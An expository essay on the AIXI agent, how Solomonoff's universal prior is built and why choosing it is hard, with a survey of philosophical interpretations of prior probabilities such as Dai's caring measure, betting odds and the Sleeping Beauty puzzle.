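# What the probabilities in an ideal prior mean, and why a universal prior for AIXI is hard to construct

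## Background: priors, programs and the AIXI agent

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that acts in an unknown environment to maximize its expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and expanded it into a book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2005. Programmers can only approximate AIXI, because no computer can finish the calculation needed to find its exact next action. Theorists use it as a standard of comparison, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

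An agent in an unknown environment needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses about that environment before observing anything. AIXI's prior covers every program that could be producing what the agent observes. Hutter took this idea from Ray Solomonoff, whose *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) derived probabilities from the lengths of computer programs. The rest of AIXI is fairly conventional decision theory, so most of what is unusual about the agent comes from its prior. An ideal prior, if one exists, is the prior that a reasoner with unlimited time and memory ought to start from.

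### Bayes's rule and the need for a prior

Suppose a gambler holds a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the coin is fair. Three tosses come up heads. To revise the 90 per cent using Bayes's rule, the gambler multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1.

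P(hypothesis given data) = P(data given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

A fair coin gives three heads with probability 1/8, so its product is 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125. A two-headed coin always gives three heads, so its product is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing both by their sum, 0.2125, gives 53 per cent for the fair coin and 47 per cent for the two-headed one. The gambler predicts the next toss by averaging the two hypotheses' predictions with these new weights, which gives 0.53 × 1/2 + 0.47 × 1, or about 74 per cent for heads.

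A second gambler who began at 50–50 and saw the same tosses would now be 89 per cent sure that the coin was two-headed and would give the next toss a 94 per cent chance of heads. The two gamblers disagree only because their priors differ. After ten heads in a row they would nearly agree, giving the two-headed coin probabilities of 99.1 and 99.9 per cent. But a gambler who initially gave the two-headed coin a probability of zero would stay at zero even after a million heads, because zero times anything is zero.

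Anyone who reasons this way needs a prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that today's beliefs come from yesterday's beliefs plus what has happened since, and yesterday's from those of the day before, until we reach starting beliefs that don't come from earlier ones. They add that enough experience removes the influence of these starting beliefs, but that the choice matters in realistic cases.

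A prior that treats all hypotheses alike depends on what counts as one hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a thousand draws from an urn of black and white balls, with each ball put back before the next draw. One person might consider every possible number of black balls drawn, from 0 to 1,000, equally likely. Another might consider every possible sequence of colours equally likely, which puts nearly all the probability on counts near 500. After ten black balls in a row, the first person gives the next ball an 11 in 12 chance of being black. The second still gives it a 1 in 2 chance, and always will, because that prior makes every draw independent of the ones before. If the list of hypotheses is infinite, they can't all have equal probability, because any positive probability repeated infinitely many times adds up to more than 1, and zeros add up to zero.

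So some hypotheses have to start with more probability than others. Solomonoff's proposal was to let the length of a program decide which.

### Programs and their lengths

Alan Turing described the Turing machine in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. Mathematicians believe that this simple machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. This belief, the Church–Turing thesis, has no proof, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out that every serious attempt to define "fixed procedure" differently has led to the same class of solvable problems.

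A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. It reads a coded description of the other machine from its tape and then behaves as that machine would, much as one laptop runs any software. The string of bits it reads is a program, and the number of bits is the program's length. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own code, and the same task may need a long program on one and a short program on another. We therefore have to pick one universal machine, called the reference machine, before we can say how long a program a task needs.

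With a reference machine in place it becomes possible to measure how complicated something is. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits, one consisting of a thousand 9s and one random. The number made of 9s has a very short program, a loop that prints "9" a thousand times. The random number has no pattern for a program to exploit, so the program has to contain the digits themselves. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on the reference machine U:

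K(x) = the smallest length(p) among all programs p with U(p) = x

Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, a result called the invariance theorem. The measure is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff discovered it first. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, quote Kolmogorov as saying that he reached similar conclusions in 1963–1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that the measure was a side product for Solomonoff, who was looking for a way to predict.

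### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff explains the construction using coin tosses in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), much of which he had presented in 1984. A universal machine reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, so it can never change what it has printed. Each time the machine reads an input bit, a fair coin toss determines whether that bit is 1 (heads) or 0 (tails). The Solomonoff prior of a data string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

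It is easy to see how length comes in. A particular program of 3 bits turns up with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and a program of n bits with probability 2 to the power minus n. Every additional bit halves the weight. Solomonoff counts a program only up to the last bit that it needs in order to print x. No program on the list is then the beginning of another, so two of them can never turn up in the same run of tosses, and their probabilities simply add:

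M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all such programs p whose output begins with x

Suppose that a toy machine has only three programs that print anything, with lengths of 3, 5 and 8 bits, and that the first bit of data is 0.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight | Share before any data | Share after a first bit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 111111… | 1/8 = 32/256 | 32/41 (78%) | 0 |
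| B | 5 bits | 010101… | 1/32 = 8/256 | 8/41 (20%) | 8/9 (89%) |
| C | 8 bits | 001100… | 1/256 | 1/41 (2%) | 1/9 (11%) |

Before any data, program A holds most of the weight, and a reasoner with this prior expects a 1. The 0 eliminates A completely. B and C both predicted it, so they keep their weights, 8/256 and 1/256, and the ratio of 8 to 1 between them. B continues with a 1 and C with a 0. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is therefore 8/9. If the next bit is a 0 all the same, B goes too, and program C, which began with about 2 per cent, is the only explanation left. (The three weights add up to only 41/256, since on most runs of coin tosses this machine prints nothing; a prior of this kind may fall short of a total of 1.)

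This is Bayes's rule again. The weights are the prior, each program gives the data a probability of either 1 or 0, and the prediction is a weighted average over the programs that match the data. The prediction is a probability even though all three programs are deterministic, because the reasoner does not know which of them is running.

The coin tosses spread probability evenly over the code that generates histories, rather than over the histories themselves, as the prior that failed with the urn did. According to *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, someone who assumes that the history of the world is a random string can learn nothing from the past, whereas someone who assumes that the code behind the history is a random string can learn a great deal. This is because a long string with a pattern has some short program, and random tosses are far more likely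 to produce that program than the string itself.

Many authors write the same prior in another form, as a weighted average of all the hypotheses ν that a program can specify, including those that involve chance, where each hypothesis has weight 2^(−K(ν)). The two forms agree up to a constant factor for sequence prediction, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) says that swapping one for the other is common.

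The total prediction error of the Solomonoff prior is bounded. Suppose a program of b bits describes the source of the data, which may be random. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the prior assigns to a 1 and the source's actual probability of producing a 1, and square it. Solomonoff states that the expected sum of these squares over the whole sequence is less than b times the natural logarithm of √2, or about 0.35b. For a 100-bit program, the expected sum stays below 35 even if the sequence never ends, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The reasoner doesn't need to know the source or the length of its program. Vitányi summarizes the result by saying that a single universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

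Nobody can compute this prior. That would require finding every program that prints x, and there is no general method for determining which of the programs still running will eventually print something. Solomonoff thought this was unavoidable because a method that can discover every describable regularity in data cannot be computable. He regarded the prior as something to approximate.

### From prediction to action

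In 2000, Hutter added an agent that interacts with the machine. He modelled the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes its reply on the other, the agent reads the reply, and the cycle repeats. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the definition below, in the form that most later work uses.

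At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

A hypothesis about the environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards, or probabilities for them. Its output at step t may depend on actions up to that step but not on later ones. Such a program could model a chess opponent, a weather system or a casino. Hutter does not assume that situations ever repeat, which is unusual in reinforcement learning.

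Next come the weights. A universal prior w gives a positive weight w(ν) to every environment ν in this class, with a total of at most 1. The universal mixture, written ξ, is the weighted average of all the environments:

ξ(observations and rewards, given actions) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards, given actions)

The weights 2^(−K(ν)), taken from Solomonoff, form one of many universal priors. As the agent's history grows, Bayes's rule shifts the weights as it did in the toy example. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs that become inconsistent with the history.

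The agent also needs a way to compare a reward now with a reward later. An agent that looked only at the next reward would do badly at many tasks. Hutter's example is chess with a reward only for winning, where nearly every single move brings nothing. Adding up all future rewards without limit does not work either, because the sum may be infinite for good and bad policies alike. Leike and Hutter multiply the reward at each step by a discount factor, chosen so that the factors have a finite sum. If the factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a constant reward of 1 is worth exactly 1 in total, and the first reward counts for as much as all the later ones together. (Hutter's version of 2000 used a horizon instead, a fixed number of steps for the agent to look ahead.)

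AIXI is then the policy that maximises expected discounted reward under the universal mixture ξ. After a given history, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, and if two actions tie, either will do. An action's expected reward is an average over everything that the agent might observe and receive next, weighted by the probabilities that ξ gives, assuming that the agent takes the best action after each outcome. Those later actions are found in the same way, so the calculation alternates between averaging over outcomes and maximising over actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI in one line as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, for any prior that is positive everywhere.

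### What an agent does not get to see

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method, but the guarantee for prediction carries over only in part. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent will see the same weather as if she had said 90 per cent, so she can learn from a bad forecast. An agent's actions, however, affect what it observes, and if it turns left it never learns what it would have found on the right. In his first paper, Hutter distinguished passive systems, whose output has no influence on the environment, from active ones such as game players, which no method of pure prediction can replace.

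For example, suppose an agent chooses between two levers forever, with discount factors 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has two hypotheses about the right lever, program R1, in which it always gives a reward of 1, and program R0, in which it always gives 0.

Suppose R1 has 3 bits and R0 has 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80 and 20 per cent of the total weight. If the agent tries the right lever and R1 is true, it can collect 1 at every step, for a total value of 1. If R0 is true, it gets nothing once and then goes back to the left lever, for a total value of 0.25. The expected value of trying the right lever is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. Staying on the left has a value of only 0.5, so the agent tries the right lever and finds out which program is true.

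Now suppose R1 is 5 bits long and R0 is 3. The expected value of trying the other lever falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the agent stays on the left. It receives 0.5, as both programs predicted, so neither is eliminated and their shares remain at 20 and 80 per cent. The agent therefore makes the same choice at every later step. If R1 is the true program, the agent misses half of the available reward for ever, even though its predictions about the lever it pulls are always correct.

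Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but in general not the value of those it doesn't take. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic. They say AIXI balances exploration and exploitation by itself, because an action that promises useful information also has a high expected reward. This is a fair description of the agent with the short R1. But the agent calculates expected reward using its current weights, which at the start are the prior, so the agent with the long R1 followed the same rule and had no reason to explore.

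A poor prior causes only a limited number of errors in prediction, but it can prevent an acting agent from ever gathering the evidence that would correct it. Hutter did not expect the choice of prior to matter much. In his 2000 paper, he described the model as depending only "(slightly)" on the universal machine, and in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) he presented the theory as free of parameters and AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Genewein and colleagues report that many researchers still consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, though they allow that it may matter in practice. However, Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that some universal priors make AIXI misbehave drastically. The lengths of R1 and R0 depend on the reference machine, and on a different machine the longer one could become the shorter. The definition of AIXI requires only that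 every environment receive some positive weight, so someone has to choose the weights.

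## Deciding what the probabilities express

Choosing the weights is hard without knowing what they mean. In the lever example, program R1 had a weight of 1/8 before the agent had observed anything. That number might be a fact about the world or about the agent, and we would check it differently in each case.

The mathematics of probability doesn't determine what probabilities express. Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 require only that no probability is negative, that all the possibilities together have probability 1, and that the probability of either of two mutually exclusive events happening is the sum of their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), mass, length and area satisfy the same axioms once scaled to a total of 1, and the axioms don't determine which probabilities to start with. Philosophers therefore look for an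 interpretation, an account of what the numbers measure.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, asked what probabilities measure when they are weights on whole worlds. One reader saw no need for an interpretation if people would act the same way under all of them. Dai answered that different interpretations suggest different ways of looking for the right prior and different decision theories.

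### The standard interpretations

For a frequentist, the probability of an event is the share of similar cases in which it happens. This definition works for dice and life insurance, but David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, doubts that it works for much else. A 10 per cent chance of rain tomorrow would mean that it rains on 10 per cent of sufficiently similar days, and it isn't clear which days those are. For the chance that the war between Russia and Ukraine ends in 2026, there is no series of cases to count. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing similar cases the reference class problem. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out that the right class depends on which evidence is relevant, and that it is unclear how to judge relevance without already using probabilities. The problem is worse for a prior held before all observation,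 because we have seen only one world and can't count how often worlds run on short programs.

A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. The chance that a radium atom decays within a year, about 0.0004, is a natural example, and it makes sense for a single atom. For worlds, we would need a set-up that produces worlds. Solomonoff's machine with its coin tosses would be one, but he described it as a way of defining the numbers, and nobody has evidence that such a machine made our world. Propensities also run from cause to effect, while Bayes's rule also runs backwards. A machine may have a tendency to print a 0, but a printed 0 has no tendency to have come from program B. (Philosophers know this as Humphreys' paradox.)

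Physical chance can appear in the hypotheses of AIXI's universal mixture, but not in the prior over them. The mixture is a sum of terms w(ν) × ν(observations), where w(ν) is the prior weight of hypothesis ν. If ν describes a radium atom, the 0.0004 inside ν can be a propensity, but w(ν) must be something else. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, recommends treating each interpretation as an account of a separate subject, and each term of the mixture multiplies probabilities from two of those subjects.

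Logical probability comes closer to what an ideal prior needs. It is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and its defenders hold that we can work this out by reasoning alone, just as we can work out whether one statement implies another. Rudolf Carnap developed the most systematic version. If each of three objects is either black or not, there are eight complete descriptions of the three. Equal weights on all eight would rule out learning, as they did for the colour sequences from the urn. Carnap instead gave a weight of 1/4 to each possible number of black objects (none, one, two or three) and divided it equally among the descriptions with that number. Seeing one black object then raises the probability that another is black from 1/2 to 2/3.

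Infinitely many other assignments also allow learning, however. Carnap later described a whole family of them with a parameter λ. If s objects have been examined, and s_j of them were of kind j out of k possible kinds, then

P(the next object is of kind j) = (s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

Suppose there are three colours of ball and the first ten drawn are black. With λ = 3, the next ball has an 85 per cent chance of being black. With λ = 30, it has a 50 per cent chance. Nothing in logic favours one value of λ. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the subjective interpretation, said in 1926 that he couldn't perceive any such logical relations and that other people disagreed about them. More recently, Timothy Williamson has dropped the claim that the relations are logical but kept the idea of an initial distribution that measures the "intrinsic plausibility" of hypotheses before any investigation. This nearly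 describes an ideal prior, but Williamson refuses to define intrinsic plausibility further, so his account doesn't help anyone find the probabilities.

Ramsey instead interpreted a probability as subjective credence, meaning someone's degree of confidence. This interpretation is the easiest to understand, but it requires a believer, and every human believer has already observed a great deal. An artificial agent could start with no observations, and its prior would then be whatever its designer wrote into it. We would know what the probabilities do inside the agent, but not which ones the designer should have chosen.

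### Dai's four readings

Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds, where a world is a complete history of a universe. He lists four readings of these weights, each of which he had held at some point. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, X with weight 0.8 and Y with weight 0.2.

The most familiar reading is that only one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one. The reasoner is 80 per cent confident that X is real and Y is not. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would also have to be very lucky to be alive. And since we know nothing about the process that makes one world real, we have nothing to base the weights on.

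Alternatively, all possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the reasoner is in. Luck is no longer a puzzle, because lifeless worlds have no observers. But before observing anything, the reasoner has no reason to expect to be in one world rather than another, so the weights should be equal, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. Some readers replied that mathematicians often spread probability evenly over infinite sets, such as the numbers between 0 and 1. Dai answered that this works for an interval but not for the set of all integers. Another reader added that the numbers between 0 and 1 can be matched one to one with all the real numbers, but that an even spread over the first set becomes an uneven spread over the second.

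A third possibility is that worlds differ in how real they are, and the weights measure this. X would be four times as real as Y. Some people call this quantity "measure" or "reality fluid". Dai finds it arbitrary that some worlds are more real than others. Also, before observing anything, we know no more about the distribution of reality fluid than about a process that picks one real world. Quantum mechanics may offer a natural measure for the branches of a single quantum world. A reader suggested this in the discussion of Dai's post, but the reply was that quantum mechanics is false in infinitely many possible worlds.

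Finally, all worlds may be real, and the weights may be a caring measure, which expresses how much the reasoner cares about each world. Standard decision theory multiplies each probability by a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, and a degree of caring can replace the degree of belief in that product. The choice of which worlds to care about is again arbitrary, but Dai thinks this may be less of a problem here because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He also gives a more pessimistic view, that the caring measure just turns the problem into another hard problem about values, which may never be solved.

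### Can a prior express total ignorance?

Dai's main complaint against all four readings is arbitrariness. He argues generally that the weights should represent total ignorance, because they stand for beliefs before any observation. But any definite set of weights contains information, which anyone could infer by looking at them. The Solomonoff prior, for instance, contains information about which universal machine its author used, and Dai asks where that information came from.

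The classical attempt to express ignorance is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour any of them. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives an example where it works. If all we know about a coin is that it lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, the only reasonable prior gives each possibility a probability of 1/2.

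Spreading probability evenly gives conflicting answers when a quantity can vary continuously. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and we know nothing else. If we spread probability evenly over side length, the chance of a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2. The same cubes have faces with an area of less than 1/4 of a square foot and volumes of less than 1/8 of a cubic foot, so their chance is 1/4 if we spread probability evenly over area and 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volume. To get an answer, we have to choose which quantity to use, and that choice is the kind of information Dai describes. Hutter regards this as a reason to prefer Solomonoff's prior, which avoids the problem up to a constant factor, but he lists the dependence on the machine among the problems that remain.

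Defenders of indifference reply that equal probabilities are the right way to handle ignorance, because any other assignment would imply that we knew something. Their critics think that a completely ignorant person should assign a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, or none at all. This would satisfy Dai's demand literally, but a reasoner who began that way could never learn. If the prior probability of a hypothesis can be any number between 0 and 1, so can its probability after any amount of inconclusive evidence, because for every posterior there is some prior that leads to it.

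So a prior that is useful for learning must contain information, but it doesn't follow that every prior is arbitrary. Williamson's intrinsic plausibility, if it exists, would also be information, and a prior ought to contain it. Dai argues from the assumption that the right starting point is ignorance. Someone who believes in evidential support can reject that assumption, but they would still have to explain how we could know the right one.

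Dai considers evolution as one possible source. People are born with useful expectations that natural selection has built into their genes. Selection changes how common a gene is in much the same way that learning changes the probability of a hypothesis. If a tenth of a population carries a gene, and carriers leave twice as many offspring as everyone else, the gene's share in the next generation is 0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 18 per cent. Bayes's rule gives the same result for a hypothesis with a prior of 10 per cent that makes the data twice as likely as its rival does.

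Dai answers that this only moves the problem back. If we can trust the expectations in our genes, it is because evolution works approximately like Bayesian updating. Our prior is then approximately evolution's posterior, and evolution's own prior is as unexplained as ours was. Hutter uses the same relation to construct a subjective prior. A person's subjective prior can be an objective prior updated on everything the person has experienced, but this method requires an objective prior to begin with.

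Billions of years of evidence have probably made evolution's starting point irrelevant for many hypotheses, but evidence can't separate hypotheses that agree about everything that has happened so far. Matolcsi gives the example of a law of nature under which the sun rises every day until some future date and never again. This law fits the whole history of life exactly as well as the ordinary one does. Our ancestors' experience can't have ruled it out, so if we are right to find it implausible, the reason must lie in the prior.

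### The case for the caring measure

These considerations led Dai to lean towards caring, because arbitrariness is least of a problem on that reading. A similar idea in academic philosophy came from quantum physics. On Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. If Alice measures the spin of a particle, one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". Greaves (2003) argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that Alice isn't uncertain. She knows that she will see "up" and that she will see "down", and there is no further fact about which successor is really her.

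Alice still has to make decisions, such as whether to accept a bet that pays the successor who sees "up" and takes money from the one who sees "down". Greaves argues that decision theory applies to such choices even without uncertainty, as long as we read the number on each branch as how much Alice cares about her successor there. On this view, caring about one's future has always just meant caring about later people with the right connections to oneself, and it makes little difference if there are several of them.

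Greaves takes the numbers from quantum mechanics, arguing that Alice should care about each branch in proportion to its squared amplitude, which textbooks treat as a probability. David Deutsch and David Wallace had tried to prove that rational agents must use these numbers, but their proof assumes that an agent is indifferent between ways of carrying out a measurement when the state, the quantity measured and the prizes are the same. Greaves concedes that this assumption is much less appealing without uncertainty, and so accepts the rule for caring as a basic principle. Dai's version is more open to objection because the set of all possible worlds has no squared amplitudes to determine how much an agent should care about each world.

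The caring measure also has to account for learning. In the discussion of Dai's post, a reader asked what it means to give a coin a 0.5 chance of heads, and was told that it means you care equally about your selves that see heads and your selves that see tails. The reader then imagined an altruist who sees tails and still cares about the people in the heads worlds. The altruist would be practically certain that the coin in her own world landed tails, but it is unclear what that certainty would express.

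Dai referred the reader to his updateless decision theory. An ordinary Bayesian agent revises its weights after each observation, whereas an updateless agent keeps its original weights on all worlds and chooses a whole policy, including what to do after seeing tails. The altruist can therefore keep heads at 0.5 even after she sees tails. Her actions after seeing tails have no effect in the heads worlds, so only the tails worlds matter for that part of her policy, and she acts as if she were certain of tails. Dai sees Bayesian updating as an approximation to updateless choice that works in most situations.

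### Wishful thinking

One objection is that people could then believe whatever they like. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the world described by science may well kill him. He asked why, if there is no fact about which world is real, he shouldn't put all the weight on worlds where everything happens to go his way.

Dai replied that believing something doesn't make it true. Choosing the initial weights is a task for moral philosophy, like choosing a utility function, but once a person has the weights, the right beliefs and decisions follow from them. The convenient weights don't reflect what she cares about, so she doesn't switch to them, just as she doesn't switch to a utility function that gives everything infinite value.

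The critic still wanted to know why he should care most about simple worlds, when there are infinitely many worlds where he wins without effort and infinitely many where his success depends on how much of his skin is covered in red body paint. Dai asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone gave him a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If his behaviour would stay much the same, Dai argued, then he already cares more about simple worlds. The critic called this a good point.

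Dai's question shows that the caring measure can describe sensible people. This is a good point, but it doesn't show that the weights are degrees of caring, because belief can describe those people too. Someone who thinks that lottery tickets nearly always lose would also keep her money. The critic remembered that wishful thinking had failed when he tried it in his youth, and he took this as evidence about the world he lives in.

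Others think values have no place in probability. One reader of Matolcsi's essay expects the sun to rise tomorrow because the norms behind inductive reasoning seem right, not because of special concern for worlds with sunrises. Norms and values may both lack objective proof, but this reader sees no reason to call them by the same name. Dai would say that probability belongs to decision theory and is not part of reality.

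The objection is stronger when it comes to evidence. If a coin has landed heads about half the time, we usually take this as a reason to expect the same in future. But if every sequence of tosses happens in some world, any record is consistent with the theory, and the weights have to determine which records should surprise us. Caring only a little about a world doesn't seem to be a reason to doubt that I am in it. Greaves faces the same problem and answers it with an account of confirmation in which degrees of caring can fill the role of probabilities, though she grants that the account is not self-evident. The caring measure explains choices well, but it needs extra assumptions to explain why observations support one theory over another.

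### Trading the prior against the utility function

An agent's choices can't show whether it gives a world more weight because it thinks that world is more likely or because it cares more about what happens there. Suppose an agent can take action A, with a payoff of 1 in world X and 3 in world Y, or action B, with a payoff of 2 in X and 0 in Y. If it gives X a weight of 0.8 and Y a weight of 0.2, A has a weighted value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and B has 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The agent takes B whether the weights express how likely it thinks each world is or how much it cares about each.

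A second agent gives each world a weight of 0.5. To compensate, its payoffs are 1.6 times the first agent's in X and 0.4 times the first agent's in Y.

| | World X | World Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Action A | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Action B | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Second agent: weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Action A | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Action B | 3.2 | 0 | 1.6 |

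The expected values are identical, so the agents make the same choice. This works for any two sets of positive weights, provided that weight times utility stays the same in every world:

w′(x) × U′(x) = w(x) × U(x)

The two agents also make the same choices after updating on evidence. Suppose they both observe something that had a probability of 1/2 in X and was certain in Y. By Bayes's rule, the first agent's weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the second agent's become 1/3 and 2/3. A is now worth 1.67 and B 1.33 to the first agent, while A is worth 1.33 and B 1.07 to the second. The second agent's values are all smaller by the same factor, so the ranking is the same and both agents switch to A.

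The usual way to separate probability from utility is to assume that a prize is worth the same in every world. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it had one particular probability function, but that function is unique only under this assumption. AIXI's definition includes a similar assumption, since a reward of 1 counts the same in every environment. A designer who cared more about some environments than others would have to build that preference into the prior.

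### Betting odds and Sleeping Beauty

Perhaps there is nothing more to probability than an agent's choices, and we should define it by them. Bruno de Finetti used bets to define your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

This definition gives a reason for obeying the axioms. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and your prices are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for a ticket on "A or B". An opponent can buy the ticket on "A or B" from you for 0.5 and sell you the two separate tickets for 0.6 in total. Whatever happens, the payments on the tickets cancel out, and you have lost 0.1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If your probabilities obey the axioms, nobody can make a Dutch book against you, and your probabilities are called coherent.

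But a person's price for a bet also depends on how much they would value the payout if the event happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Matolcsi, who is sympathetic to defining probabilities by bets, raises a similar problem with hyperinflation. Suppose you give hyperinflation a 10 per cent chance, it would cut a dollar to a tenth of its present value, and all bets pay out afterwards. A ticket that pays a dollar in case of hyperinflation is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to you, and a dollar paid in either case is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.91. Your fair price for the ticket is 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1 cents, although your confidence is 10 per cent. The same problem arises with the two agents in the table. Each would pay 0.8 for a ticket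 on X, because the second agent values payments in X more.

Matolcsi therefore tries bets on something other than money, and tests them on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and after each awakening she takes a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes up, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2 because the coin is fair, while others answer 1/3 because, over many repetitions, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

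If she bets money, the answer is 1/3. Suppose she makes a bet at every awakening that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she bets once and wins $2. If it lands tails, she bets twice and loses $2 in total. She breaks even on average, so these odds are fair, and they correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

Now suppose she bets on chocolate. At each awakening, she can choose to get a piece if the coin landed heads, or a piece if a random number generator gives a number below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she values both options equally. Choosing heads gives her one piece with probability 1/2. If two pieces she forgets are worth twice as much as one, choosing the generator is worth 1/2 × p + 1/2 × 2p, or 1.5p. The two choices are worth the same when p = 1/3.

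But she might think that having exactly the same experience twice, and forgetting it, is no better than having it once. Then only the chance of getting at least one piece matters. With two awakenings this chance is 1 − (1 − p)², so the condition becomes

1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1/2

This gives p = 0.382. If a repeated pleasure is worth something, but less than a new one, her "probability" lies between 0.333 and 0.382. Matolcsi holds this view of chocolate, but he finds it an unnatural way for probabilities to work. One reader objected that no human could have exactly the same experience twice, so two pieces should count as two, as they would for two people. That may resolve the difficulty for Beauty, but Matolcsi expects it to arise wherever an observer has copies, as would happen in an infinite universe.

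His best candidate is a bet on a happy planet that would appear far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. It handles hyperinflation well and again gives Beauty 1/3. It fails for questions such as how many alien civilisations exist, because another happy planet might be worth less in a universe that already has many.

Matolcsi also considers defining probability by a formal prior such as Solomonoff's. His test case is a friend who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi wants to be able to say that the friend is wrong, and a formal prior would let him say that 50 per cent is far from the ideal answer. However, the prior covers only computable worlds, it may give great weight to simulations, and on some universal machine Bigfoot's presence next door takes very few bits to describe. A reader added a more basic objection. When we ask about Bigfoot, we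 are guessing whether Bigfoot is in the room, not what an ideal predictor would predict. It is reasonable to give even odds on the next binary digit of pi, though an ideal predictor would predict the digit correctly. And if our probabilities were guesses about the ideal predictor's, we would still have to explain what makes those guesses good.

Matolcsi concludes that probability is useful for everyday questions but not for all questions. Where it fails, he prefers to ask which action leads to a better world. He acknowledges that he still needs some way of weighing an action's consequences in infinitely many possible worlds against each other. A set of weights for that purpose would do the same job as a prior.

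### Coherence as the only constraint

Many Bayesians would say that this search for the right numbers is misguided. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the "Bayesian establishment view", which goes back to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage. On this view, rationality requires people to have coherent degrees of belief and to update them by Bayes's rule, but it places no further constraint on the prior. A prior expresses a person's assumptions about how the past bears on the future, and nobody can justify these absolutely. They suit some circumstances and not others, so in that sense no prior is universal.

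Dai asks where the information in a prior comes from. On this view, it comes from the person, who doesn't have to justify it with a derivation. This view also explains why people with different priors can reason perfectly from the same data and still disagree.

The drawback of strict subjectivism is that it gives no grounds for faulting Matolcsi's friend. He can be 50 per cent sure that Bigfoot exists and still be coherent, as long as he gives the other 50 per cent to Bigfoot not existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that coherence is to degrees of belief roughly what consistency is to ordinary beliefs. Consistent beliefs can still be false, but a strict subjectivist has no standard like truth for calling coherent probabilities wrong.

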